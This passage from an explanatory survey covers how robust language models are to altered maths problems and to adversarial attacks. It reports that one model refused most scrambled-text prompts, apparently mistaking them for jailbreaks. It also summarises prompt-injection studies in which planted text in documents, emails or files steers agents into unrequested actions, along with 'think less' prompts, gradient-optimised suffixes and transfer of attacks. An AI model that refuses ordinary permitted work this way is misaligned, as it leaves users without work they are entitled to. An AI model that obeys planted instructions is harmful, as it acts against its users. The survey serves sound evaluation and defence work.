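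The averages combine results that differ greatly by type of scrambling. All the models did fairly well on substitutions, but Qwen3 and the R1 distillation scored 0% on the zigzag and on problems mixed character by character. On the AIME 2024 problems, Gemini solved 99% in the horizontal snake and 65% in the vertical one, while Qwen3 solved 16% and about 1%. The same models would have shown much smaller average drops on a benchmark with more substitutions and fewer grids.

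### What a wrong answer can mean

Golikov and colleagues conclude that the reasoning of open-weight models is overfitted to the usual format of maths problems. But the benchmark scores only the final answer, so a model that cannot read a grid fails even if it could do the maths.

Suppose a model restores a problem correctly with probability *d*, and solves a correctly restored problem with probability *s*. Ignoring lucky answers, its accuracy is

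*d* × *s*

Qwen3 usually scores about 85% on such problems. If it also solves about 85% of the scrambled problems it restores (*s*), then restoring 19% of the problems (*d*) would be enough to explain its 16% score on the horizontal snake. In that case, it would be reasoning as well as usual about the few problems it restored.

Decoding must be almost perfect to be useful. A model that places each character correctly 99% of the time would restore a 300-character problem without error only about 5% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy per character, that rises to about 74%. In practice, a model can use context to guess a damaged word but not a digit.

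Golikov and colleagues attribute the worst results to tokenization, because scrambling breaks words into single characters that the model rarely sees alone. This is probably only part of the explanation. Zhuo and colleagues found that splitting correctly spelled words into single letters lowered the GSM8K score of another version of this Qwen model by less than 3 points. That model seems to read separate letters fairly easily when they are in the right order, so the difficulty may lie mostly in working out the order.

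Asking the models only to write out the restored problem would measure *d* directly. Each model's accuracy on the problems it restored correctly would then show whether its reasoning had also got worse.

Golikov and colleagues cut off any response that reached about 32,000 tokens and counted it as wrong, so some failures are responses that never reached an answer. When the problem text ran round the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron 7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens and solved none of the problems. Many of its responses probably hit the limit, and a higher limit might have let a few reach the correct answer, although the team describes these responses as unproductive loops.

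The 32,000-token limit explains less of Qwen3's failure on the vertical snake, where its responses averaged 13,000 tokens. With that average, no more than about 40% of them can have reached the limit. Since Qwen3 solved only about 1% of these problems, most of its responses must have ended before the limit with a wrong answer or none.

Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, refused most of the prompts that involved rearranging characters, and these refusals account for much of its 52% drop. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassify scrambled text as a jailbreak.

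Claude's average drop is almost the same as Nemotron 7B's, but the two models pose different risks. Refusals and wrong answers both count as errors in an accuracy score. However, a program can detect a refusal and pass the problem to a person or another model, while a wrong answer that looks finished may go unnoticed.

The comparison between closed and open-weight models is also uneven. The team ran GPT-5.4 and Claude at their highest reasoning settings, so some of GPT-5.4's advantage could come from longer reasoning.

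### Several problems in one prompt

Golikov and colleagues ran a further experiment without the decoding. They put several unaltered AIME problems in one prompt, told the model that the problems were unrelated, and scored only the answer to the last one. The earlier problems and their solutions were thus a large amount of irrelevant text, most of it written by the model itself.

All five open-weight models became less accurate on the last problem. The closed models, which Golikov and colleagues tested only with one problem and with four, kept more of their accuracy. They describe the decline as independent of scale because it affected models from 7B to 120B, but the amount of decline could still depend on model size.

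An earlier test of the same idea suggests that model size does matter. In *REST* (2025), R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 54.2% of AIME 2024 problems when given one at a time and 16.5% when given several at once, a loss of 38 points or 69% of its score. The full DeepSeek-R1 lost 29%, which is a smaller loss whether that figure means points or a share of its score.

The losses also depended on how difficult the problems were. On GSM8K, the 7B distillation lost only 0.43% and the 32B distillation 0.04%. Putting several easy problems in one prompt did almost no harm, so the number of problems alone cannot explain the losses on AIME.

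Golikov and colleagues attribute the decline to what they call attention dilution. They divided the text into the instructions, the earlier problems with their solutions, and the last problem with its solution. For each token *t* that the model wrote while solving the last problem, they added up the attention it paid to every token *j* in a region *R*:

μ_*R*(*t*) = Σ *A*_*t*,*j*, summed over all *j* in *R*

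Here *A* is the attention weight, and the weights for each token add up to 1. The team averaged the totals over all the tokens in the last solution, separately for each layer. They did this for Qwen3 and the two Nemotron models, on prompts with four problems. In the middle and late layers, 10% to 16.5% of the attention went to the three earlier problems. The team sees this as interference that builds up as a model reasons, even within a single problem.

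These figures are weak evidence for that explanation. If all four solutions were equally long, the earlier problems would make up at least three-quarters of the worked text, so 10% to 16.5% of the attention is a small share. The measurement also does not show whether the model made more errors when more of its attention went to the earlier problems. In the experiments with misspelled problems, the amount of diverted attention did not predict which models lost the most accuracy.

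Simpler explanations are also possible. Some answers may have been marked wrong because they ran out of tokens, as the limit was 128,000 for the whole response and the team again counted such answers as wrong. A model may also reason less about each problem when it has several to solve.

An experimenter could test these explanations by deleting the earlier solutions just before the model starts the last problem. If accuracy recovered even though the model had the same number of tokens left to write, the earlier text would be the cause of the drop. Golikov and colleagues propose building a similar reset into future models, which would summarise their progress and discard the rest. A developer with several separate problems can already get much the same benefit by sending each in its own prompt.

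### Whether more reasoning protects a model

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to restore a damaged problem or check a suspicious number, but also more chances to make a mistake. The maths results so far are mixed. Thinking helped open-weight models with most kinds of misspelling, and the R1 distillations withstood the one-word attack better than models with the same base. However, GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy to typing errors when thinking was on, and Nemotron 7B wrote very long responses to scrambled problems without solving them.

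These experiments compare different models, or the same model with thinking on and off. Two other studies varied the amount of reasoning in increments, but they mostly measured something other than maths accuracy.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's closed models o1-preview and o1-mini. The tasks included addition, multiplication and problems from the MATH benchmark. Each prompt contained a passage that the model was told to ignore, and the attacker could write almost anything in it. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer.

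They tried several attacks on these tasks:

- **Many examples.** The attacker fills the passage with problems that already have the desired kind of wrong answer, hoping that the model will continue the pattern.
- **An automated attacker.** Another language model writes the passage, learns why it failed and tries again, up to 25 times.
- **Optimised embeddings.** A program replaces the words of the passage with lists of numbers and adjusts them until the model gives the desired answer. Ordinary users of a closed model cannot do this.

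When the attacker used many examples, the attack's success rate for any fixed number of them fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. With the "seven times" goal, the success rate first rose with a little more reasoning, apparently because the model needed it to work out the attacker's pattern. More reasoning also helped against optimised embeddings on nearly all the tasks, though attacks with enough embeddings still worked well.

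An attack succeeds only if the model gives an answer the attacker wants, so these success rates do not measure accuracy. The right answer to the baker's problem is 48, and the attacker would want 42, 49 or 336. A model that left out the burnt rolls and answered 54 would be wrong, but the attack would still have failed. The maths tasks therefore show that more reasoning made the models less likely to follow the planted text, but not necessarily more likely to be right.

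The benefit also depends on the model using its reasoning time. Zaremba and colleagues found a "think less" attack, a prompt that tries to make a model cut its reasoning short. It worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Developers can watch for the attack because an unusually short chain of thought is easy to detect.

Outside maths, more reasoning made the models better at ignoring instructions planted in web pages, but it did little against an automated attacker that rephrased requests for harmful information. Zaremba and colleagues think this is because the attacker often found wordings that did not clearly break the rules.

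In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the idea with 12 open-weight reasoning models of 7B to 32B parameters, including distillations of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 models and Microsoft's Phi models. They gave each model a reasoning budget of 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a model used up its budget, they ended its thinking and asked for the final answer. If a model stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

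Their three tests check whether a model ignores an instruction planted in a document, whether it avoids revealing a secret in its prompt, and whether it refuses harmful requests. None of them measures maths accuracy. The table gives examples of how the share of robust responses changed as the budget grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

| Test | Judged by the final response | Judged by the reasoning text |
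|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | QwQ-32B: about 35% → 75% | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B: about 90% → below 20% |
| Secret in the prompt | QwQ-32B: about 60% → 80% | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B: down by about 60% |
| Harmful request | Qwen3-8B: about 70% throughout | Models down by 20% to 40% |

QwQ-32B is a reasoning model from the developer of Qwen. Wu and colleagues attribute its gains to the prompt, which explicitly told the model not to follow instructions in the document. A longer chain of thought gave the model more chance to notice and apply that rule. Longer reasoning might not help when the prompt contains no such rule.

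The results reverse when harmful material in the reasoning text counts as a failure, because a longer text has more chances to include some, just as a searched attack has more chances to succeed over many attempts. If each token independently had a 0.01% chance of revealing a secret or containing other harmful material, the chance of at least one failure would be 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real tokens are not independent, but the chance can still only grow with length, since later reasoning cannot erase what a model has already written.

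Whether this is dangerous depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a secret needs to see it only once. Open-weight models write out their reasoning in full, so a service that shows this reasoning to users could leak the secret. In a maths problem, a wrong total in the reasoning does no harm if the model corrects it before answering.

Hiding the reasoning does not remove every risk. Some models use tools while they reason, for example to run a program or send a request to another service. Wu and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this without seeing the reasoning, because the model may carry out a planted instruction before it reaches its final answer.

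## The attacker's effort, and whether an attack on one model works on another

An attacker uses more computation when searching longer for a prompt that works, just as a defender does when the model reasons for longer. Comparing two models under a searched attack is therefore of little use unless the search used the same amount of computation on both. An attacker can also avoid much of the search by reusing prompts that have already worked on another model.

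In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked open-weight models of many sizes with short and long searches. They isolated the effect of size better than any of the maths experiments did, though nearly all their tasks were classification.

### A controlled test of size

Pythia, one of the two model families in the experiment, was built for this kind of research. Its ten models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They share a consistent design and were trained on the same 300 billion tokens of public text, so little besides size differs between them. Because these models are weak by current standards, Howe and colleagues added Qwen2.5, a much more capable family with models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, although Alibaba has not released its training data.

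The team turned each model into a classifier that chooses between two labels, and trained it on 20,000 examples of each task. The tasks were to decide:

- whether an email is spam
- whether a film review is positive
- which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful
- which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless
- whether two passwords match
- which of two words is longer

Large and small models did about equally well on some of these tasks before the attack. On spam detection, for example, the smallest Pythia model was right at least 98% of the time and the largest at least 99%, so a difference in ability is very unlikely to explain a difference under attack.

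The main attack adds ten tokens to the end of the text. The program uses the gradient, a calculation on the model's own weights, to estimate which changes to those tokens would most increase the probability of the wrong label. It tries a batch of promising changes, keeps the best one and repeats. The added tokens are usually gibberish, so they don't change which label is correct. A classifier should also give the same text the same label every time, so the random mistakes that complicate the one-word attack on maths problems have almost no effect here.

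Without safety training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On word length, larger Pythia models were no more robust than smaller ones. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but they were not more robust on spam or clearly so on helpfulness.

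In the seventh task, unlike the others, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models had to refuse harmful requests in their own words. Every increase in model size made the attack less successful. Howe and colleagues think this is because the models had been safety-trained, and larger models learn from that training more efficiently. But the smallest model refused only 56% of the requests before any attack, compared with 98% for the largest. Although the team counted only requests that a model had originally refused, a model that refuses about half the time may be close to complying with the requests it does refuse.

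### Effort measured in computation

Counting the steps of a search is simple, but a step costs more on a larger model. Howe and colleagues therefore counted arithmetic operations. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes approximately

6 × *N* × *D*

operations. For Pythia, *D* is always 300 billion, so training took about 1.8 trillion × *N*. The team divided the computation spent on an attack by this figure.

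For Pythia, this measure gives the same comparison as counting steps, because a step on a model ten times larger takes ten times as many operations, and so did training it. The two measures differ for Qwen2.5. Howe and colleagues estimate that Alibaba trained the 0.5B model on 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on 10.5 trillion, so the same number of steps counts as only 58% as much effort on the 0.5B model, which makes it look easier to attack.

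Larger models usually took more effort to attack relative to their training computation. Attacks on larger Pythia models took more steps to reach the same success rate. Attacks on Qwen2.5 models took a similar number of steps whatever the model's size, though each step took more computation on a larger model.

Success also rose smoothly with effort. If *ρ* is the attack's success rate and *κ* its computation, the results roughly follow

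log( *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) ) = *a* · log(*κ*) + *b*

Doubling the effort multiplies the odds of success by 2^*a*. An attack that succeeds 10% of the time would rise to 18% if *a* is 1, but only to about 14% if *a* is 0.5. In most combinations of family, task and attack, *a* was smaller for larger models, so extra effort helped the attacker less. But on the password and word-length tasks, size made little difference to *a* under the gradient-guided attack, and on the spam task, extra effort helped another attack more against larger models.

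### Training on attacked examples

Developers can make a model more robust through adversarial training, which means training it on examples altered by attacks. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current version of a model, added 200 altered examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary text. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved.

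Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total because each round required more. They kept any initial advantage but did not increase it.

This training also protected the models against some attacks it had not included. Models of all sizes trained against the gradient-guided attack also resisted a weaker one. When the attacker put the added tokens nine-tenths of the way through the text instead of at the end, large Pythia models kept most of their protection, while small ones often gained less from the training. The training did not reliably protect any model when the tokens came at the beginning.

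For a model of any given size, the attacker had the advantage, because when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling theirs. But the computation an attacker needed rose with model size, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. That extrapolates well beyond the sizes they tested. The comparison is also between a defender who trains the model once and an attacker who must repeat the computation for each new text.

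### From classification to maths

These results come from classifiers and may not carry over to maths problems. A classifier picks one of two labels, whereas a model solving a maths problem writes many tokens and can go wrong, or recover, at any of them. The password and word-length tasks are perhaps the closest to maths, because the model has to compare parts of the input exactly, and model size helped least on these tasks. In the maths experiments, however, larger models have usually lost less accuracy than smaller ones from the same family.

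Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) show in *Adversarial Math Word Problem Generation* how the attacker's effort matters on maths problems. They gave each model 100 versions of each problem, with new numbers of similar size and roundness, and counted a problem as solved only if the model got all 100 right. The models included two sizes of MetaMath, the maths-tuned Llama 2.

| Model | Versions failed on average | GSM8K, originals and all 100 versions | MultiArith, originals and all 100 versions |
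|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath 7B | 15.2% | 95 → 28% | 100 → 74% |
| MetaMath 70B | 7.9% | 98 → 50% | 99 → 86% |
| GPT-3.5 (closed) | 6.9% | 91 → 52% | 97 → 74% |

MetaMath 70B would fail about 8% of the time for a user who tries one random version of a problem, but an attacker who can try 100 versions would defeat it on half of the GSM8K problems. It did better than the smaller MetaMath on both measures, by about 7 points for a single version and 22 points for 100 versions of a GSM8K problem. The ranking of two models can also depend on the measure. GPT-3.5 failed on slightly fewer versions than MetaMath 70B, but could be defeated on more MultiArith problems.

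Faulty problems may account for part of the losses. Programs calculated the new answers, and when Xie and colleagues checked 200 of these programs for each dataset, 3.5% were invalid for GSM8K and 7.5% for MultiArith. If the test included problems with invalid programs, a model could be marked wrong without making a mistake. This matters most for MetaMath 70B on MultiArith, where the whole loss is 13 points.

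### Examples that work on another model

An attack transfers when it is found on one model and also works on another. Transfer can save an attacker most of the effort. Xie and colleagues first sent GPT-4 100 versions of each of 50 problems, which took 5,000 requests and gave an attack success rate of 10%. Sending only the versions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong gave the same rate with 456 requests. Sending only those that MetaMath 70B had got wrong gave 8% with 672 requests, a difference of about one problem out of 50.

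Attacks can transfer much better in one direction than the other. Zhou and colleagues tested whether problems altered by their synonym attack to defeat one model also defeated another, counting only problems that the second model had solved in their original form. Flan-T5-large failed 94% of the problems altered to defeat ChatGPT, and Flan-T5-xl failed 89%. ChatGPT failed only 6% and 7% of those altered to defeat the two Flan models. The team concludes that examples from more accurate models work on less accurate ones. Transfer was also uneven between two ways of prompting ChatGPT. Examples found with four solved problems in the prompt worked 45% of the time without them, compared with 21% in the other direction.

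The high figures may owe more to the weakness of the Flan models than to the examples. These models solved only about a fifth of the GSM8K problems, and the attack aimed directly at them succeeded more than 80% of the time. Almost any rewording might have made them get wrong the few problems they had solved. Testing them on problems reworded with randomly chosen synonyms would show how much the search on ChatGPT added. The samples were probably small too, since the four percentages match counts as low as 17 out of 18, 17 out of 19, 1 out of 16 and 1 out of 15.

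Zhou and colleagues also published 300 altered problems as a fixed test set, RobustMath. When Xie and colleagues tested nine models on it, four scored higher on the altered problems than on the originals.

| Model | Originals | Altered | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 2.3% | 8.3% | +6.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.3% | 18.7% | +8.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0% | 30.0% | +8.0 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 31.3% | 10.3% | −21.0 |
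| Vicuna 13B | 46.3% | 51.7% | +5.4 |
| WizardMath 13B | 71.0% | 70.3% | −0.7 |
| MetaMath 7B | 91.1% | 79.3% | −11.8 |
| GPT-3.5 (closed) | 91.1% | 75.7% | −15.4 |
| MetaMath 70B | 93.0% | 82.7% | −10.3 |

All four models that improved had solved fewer than half of the originals. A model that solves 10% of the originals can lose at most 10 points but gain up to 90, so unstable answers tend to raise its score. RobustMath also has only 214 originals for its 300 altered problems, and the scores suggest that each original counted once, however many altered versions it had. If the originals with several versions were easier than the rest, the altered set would contain a larger share of easier problems. The gains are therefore not evidence that rewording helps weak models. These models are also not robust in any useful sense. Llama 2 13B, for example, still failed 92% of the altered problems.

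### How much of the transfer is real?

The one-word attack in *MSCR* seems to transfer well even to strong models. *MSCR* tested two closed OpenAI models on the problems altered to make Gemma 3 27B fail.

| Model | GSM8K, before and after | Absolute drop | MATH-500, before and after | Absolute drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (attacked directly) | 98.1 → 77.8% | 20.3 | 92.0 → 75.0% | 17.0 |
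| o3 | 97.4 → 81.5% | 15.9 | 98.2 → 91.4% | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 → 79.1% | 17.2 | 76.0 → 68.2% | 7.8 |

The GSM8K losses are suspiciously large. The search had made Gemma fail on about 20% of the problems. If the other problems kept their original wording, nearly all of o3's additional errors must have come from that 20%, which means it failed almost four in five of them. Yet o3 had solved nearly all the GSM8K problems that Sun and colleagues padded with irrelevant sentences.

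A more likely explanation is that many of the replacements changed the right answer, as one did in the problem about Josh's house. Every competent model would then be marked wrong for solving the altered problem correctly, and the attack would appear to transfer. Comparing the models' wrong answers could test this. If o3, GPT-4o and Gemma all gave the same number, and it differed from the official answer, the replacement had probably changed the right answer.

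Checking by hand also helps. In the CatAttack experiment, manual checks showed that only about half of the apparent failures that had transferred to DeepSeek-R1 were genuine.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, compared how well attacks transfer between models on maths and on StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions. Their attack inserts extra tokens and succeeds when the model's answer stays right but its reasoning becomes wrong. One question asks how many balloons Joan, Sally and Jessica have. The inserted text included "amps-bal", which a 7B distillation of DeepSeek-R1 treated as a fourth person with two balloons. The model gave the right answer, 16, but its explanation then arrived at 18.

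Adversarial examples found on open-weight models transferred more consistently to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on GSM8K than on StrategyQA. The StrategyQA examples often worked on GPT-3.5 but much less often on GPT-4o. Jiang and colleagues suggest that attacks on multi-step problems may generalise better.

This result has little bearing on accuracy, because the attack aims to leave the answer correct. The models also had to answer before reasoning, and in that format the open-weight models solved only 10% to 25% of the GSM8K problems, so few examples were left to transfer. The reported rates imply that each open-weight model supplied roughly 13 to 31 successful GSM8K examples. Qwen2.5-7B, whose examples transferred especially well to GPT-4o, supplied about 13.

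### Within a family and beyond it

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found a clearer pattern outside maths in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They tested whether text planted in emails or files could make an AI agent take an action its user had not requested. They optimised the text on Qwen3-4B, either for one task or to work across many, and then tried it unchanged on seven other models.

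| Model | Text for one task | Text for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (attacked directly) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The attack kept part of its effect on larger Qwen models and largely failed on other model families. The drop within the Qwen family is probably smaller than it looks, because Hofer and colleagues chose only cases in which the adversarial text had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B. That selection raises the attack's success rate on the 4B model. In their full set of tasks, the same method succeeded against that model only about 23% of the time.

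The results do not show that a difference in family blocks transfer, because all the models from other families are closed commercial systems, which may also be more capable or have had more training against such attacks. An open Llama or Gemma model of about 4B parameters would have been a better comparison. Transfer may also be easier on maths, because an attack on a maths problem succeeds with any wrong answer, whereas this attack had to produce one particular action.

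### What this does to a comparison of models

A fixed test set built by attacking one model can make that model look less robust than others when it isn't. Suppose models A and B each fail 100 of 1,000 altered problems, but have only 20 failures in common. On a set made from A's failures, A scores 0% and B scores 80%. A set made from B's failures gives the opposite ranking, although the two models are equally robust.

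The transferred problems in *MSCR* may contain a milder form of this bias. Of the three models, Gemma 3 27B had the highest score on the original GSM8K problems and the lowest on the altered ones. The search had chosen those altered problems because Gemma failed them, so Gemma's fall from first to last place is not evidence that o3 and GPT-4o are more robust.

A low transfer rate does not prove robustness either. Xie and colleagues found less transfer to and from stronger models such as MetaMath 70B and GPT-3.5, but they warn that these models may simply fail on different problems. The share of altered problems that every model in a group got wrong fell from 70% for two models to 9% for all nine. One strong model is enough to lower this share, because it counts only the problems that all the models got wrong.

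Searching for adversarial prompts separately on each model avoids favouring the models that a single search did not target. But the models then answer different prompts, and the experimenter has to decide what counts as equal effort. Each attempt on a 70B model takes roughly ten times as much computation as one on a 7B model. With equal computation, the experimenter could make about ten times as many attempts on the 7B model, which would make it look less robust.

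## What a developer can learn from a comparison, and how to run one

Suppose a developer needs an open-weight model for a program that reads customers' orders and calculates what each customer owes. In a published test of two candidates, typing errors in the prompt lowered one model's accuracy on GSM8K by 8 points and the other's by 18. If that gap is larger than chance would produce, the developer can conclude that those errors reduce the first model's accuracy less on that dataset, in the versions and settings the researchers used.

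This is not a general ranking, and it doesn't show why the first model did better. It has no bearing on which model resists jailbreaks, and it doesn't give the failure rate to expect in the product. That rate depends on how often real prompts contain each kind of alteration. If a share *w*_*k* of prompts contains alteration *k*, which costs *d*_*k* points, the expected loss is

Σ *w*_*k* × *d*_*k*

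If 20% of orders contain typing errors that lower the score by 8 points, and another 5% contain an irrelevant number that lowers it by 10, the product loses 1.6 + 0.5 = 2.1 points overall. A published test can provide estimates of *d*, the drop in score, but only the developer's own records can supply *w*, the share of orders affected. The sum covers accidents but not deliberate attacks.

### How Gemma 2 9B changed places

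Gemma 2 9B looks fragile in some comparisons and robust in others. These are its results on GSM8K problems:

| Alteration | Clean and attacked accuracy | Absolute drop | Place among the models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word, found by a search | 90.8 → 53.1% | 37.7 | Third-largest drop of 12 |
| Irrelevant sentences with numbers, heaviest level | 81.3 → 32.1% | 49.2 | Second-largest drop of 9 |
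| Swapped letters in 10% of words | 80.4 → 58.6% | 21.8 | Second-smallest drop of 4 |
| Keyboard errors in 10% of words | 80.4 → 72.9% | 7.5 | Smallest drop of 4 |

Gemma 2 9B's rank changes between the two papers partly because the other models are different. In *MSCR*, the source of the one-word attack, nine models lost fewer points than Gemma 2 9B, and eight were larger, newer or trained on long chains of thought. The four models in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, which tested the typing errors, all have between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

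No other open-weight model appears in both studies, but Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are closely related. Under the one-word attack, Gemma lost 2 points more than Llama 3 but a slightly smaller share of its score, so the two were about equal. Gemma lost 10 points fewer than Llama 3.1 with keyboard errors, and 27 points more than Llama 3 with the irrelevant sentences. Unless the update from Llama 3 to 3.1 made a large difference, whether Gemma or Llama is the better choice depends on the alteration.

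Gemma's accuracy on unaltered problems also differs by 10 points between the one-word study and the typing-error study, which is more than keyboard errors lowered it. Differences in prompts, sampling settings and scoring programs can therefore affect accuracy more than altering the problems does.

A similar reversal occurs when models judge other models' answers. *MAWILE* (2026) measured how often three judges changed their verdict after a harmless change to the text. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, Gemma 3 4B was the steadiest, with a flip rate below 3 percentage points, compared with about 12 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On GSM8K, DeepSeek was the steadiest and Gemma the least steady. DeepSeek was the most accurate judge on both.

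### What comes with size and family

Models that differ in size or family usually differ in other ways too. Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B have nearly the same number of parameters, but Srivastava and colleagues measured clean GSM8K scores of 91.8% and 54.8%. They attribute the gap mainly to Qwen's 18 trillion tokens of training text and to its later training on instructions and rewards. A robustness test of these two models couldn't separate the effects of these training differences from each other or from the effect of clean accuracy, which limits how far a score can fall.

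Release date is another confounder. Llama 2 and Qwen3 come from different periods of model development, so differences between them largely reflect that gap rather than the model family.

Each family also has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the same misspelled word is split differently for different families. The tokenizer can also affect the attack. *MSCR* took some of its replacement words from each model's own vocabulary, so the word lists differed between models, and the search may have been longer for some models than for others.

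The effect of training on long chains of thought varies with the attack. In *MSCR*, the distilled reasoning models lost much less accuracy than the maths-tuned models built on the same base. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) found the opposite on medical questions, using a true statement to steer models towards a wrong inference. When the best of ten attempts was counted, this attack succeeded more often on each of the five reasoning models than on its ordinary counterpart. A model that reasons at length may be more likely to follow a plausible hint, though the comparison does not establish this.

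A developer who only has to choose between two tested models doesn't need to know which of these differences caused their results to differ. The cause matters when predicting how an untested model will behave, for instance when assuming that the 70B version will be safer than the 8B. The best evidence for that prediction comes from pairs of models that differ in little besides size.

### Test problems in the training data

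GSM8K has been public since 2021, and some of its altered versions since 2024, so a model may have seen either in training. This overlap, called contamination, can make the drop in accuracy between original and altered problems look too large or too small. Memorising the originals inflates a model's score on them, which exaggerates the drop. If the model has also memorised the altered versions, the drop may vanish even though the model is no better at handling new alterations.

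Li and colleagues posted GSM-Plus in February 2024, and Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 came out in the second half of that year. Either model could therefore have been trained on it, though the dates don't prove that either was. Srivastava and colleagues write that GSM-Plus and their two other robustness tests appeared after June 2024, so models trained earlier could not have seen them, but the February posting contradicts this for GSM-Plus.

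The pruned models in the same experiment have a clearer connection to the test. Developers usually retrain a model after removing weights to recover some of the lost ability, and Srivastava and colleagues report that most of these models were retrained on GSM8K. Their clean scores therefore partly reflect practice on the same kind of problem. The large relative drop of the pruned Llama 3.1 8B may reflect both damage from pruning and an inflated clean score.

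Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, provides some indirect evidence of contamination in general benchmarks. In October 2026 it rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the weight. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the best closed one in the previous version and 12 points behind in the new one.

Training on public questions could produce this pattern if open-weight developers had done more of it. But the company also changed the tasks, so the gap may have widened because open-weight models are worse at the new ones. A new test of scientific work in a command-line terminal has 15% of the weight, and the leading closed model beat the leading open one on it by 25 points. If the index is a plain weighted average, that test alone accounts for nearly 4 of the 12 points.

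The safest course for the developer is to test both models on problems that have never been online.

### The version the product will run

Published tests often use a model at its original precision, but products often run a quantised (compressed) copy to save space. Llama 3.1 70B takes up 132 gigabytes on disk at its original precision, 68 in an 8-bit version and 38 in a 4-bit version.

On GSM-Plus, the 8-bit versions of three models lost 0.3 to 1.4 points more accuracy than the originals. Llama 3.1 70B was the worst affected, and its drop understates the harm because quantisation also lowered its accuracy on the unaltered problems. The original solved 83.7% of the altered problems and the 8-bit version solved 80.0%, a difference of about 380 wrong answers on the 10,552 problems.

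The label "8-bit" doesn't fully identify a model either. One 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 70B solved 92.9% of the unaltered problems. Another, which also rounds the numbers the model computes as it runs, solved 94.7%, and a 4-bit version solved 95.2%. The method of compression apparently mattered more here than the number of bits.

Other studies suggest that quantisation does little harm to robustness. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) compared Llama 3 8B with five 4-bit versions on prompts with random emoji, slang and similar changes, and found that quantisation did not worsen performance. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) argues that quantisation may even help in code generation, because rounding the weights could keep a model from relying on fragile details of its input. Neither result replaces a test on maths problems, where one wrong digit can ruin the answer.

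Many developers rent a model from a hosting company instead of running it themselves. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* compares these hosts on quality, price and speed. Two hosts may serve the same weights at different precision, wrap the user's text in different templates, or cut off answers at different lengths. Any of these differences could make the same model more accurate on one host than on another.

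The reasoning setting can matter just as much. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's own report, gives separate scores for several levels of reasoning effort, and "DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max" is DeepSeek-V4-Pro at its highest level. The effect of such a setting can be large. On the new Artificial Analysis index, the closed model Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much per task. A developer who can't afford the highest setting should not rely on robustness results obtained with it.

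### The newest models are mostly untested

The leading open-weight models of late 2026, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6, appear to have no published results on altered maths word problems. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led the open-weight models on the October index, is even newer. Moonshot, its developer, released the weights only after that index appeared, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

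The standard test sets no longer attract much attention either. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists MATH-500 and AIME 2025 among its legacy tests.

Researchers have tested some of the newer models with imperfect prompts on other tasks. *EA-Bench* (2026) gave Kimi K3, Tencent's Hy4 and Qwen3.8 Max instructions with missing, redundant or conflicting information. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) applied 13 kinds of alteration to multi-turn scientific tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 88.1%, and V4 Flash's from 85.3% to 81.6%. Flash's drop was slightly smaller in both absolute and relative terms, but Pro still solved more of the altered tasks.

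These results can help a developer shortlist models for a maths product, but they can't replace a maths test. Earlier models are also a poor guide to how newer ones in the same family will perform, since Llama 2 and Llama 3 differed greatly under the same distractions.

### How many problems are enough?

A score on a test set is an estimate of how the model would do on all problems of that kind. If it solves a share *p* of *n* problems, an approximate 95% interval for its true accuracy is

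*p* ± 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

For a score of 90%, this gives:

| Problems | Typical source | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | One year of AIME | ±10.7 points |
| 100 | Many follow-up experiments | ±5.9 points |
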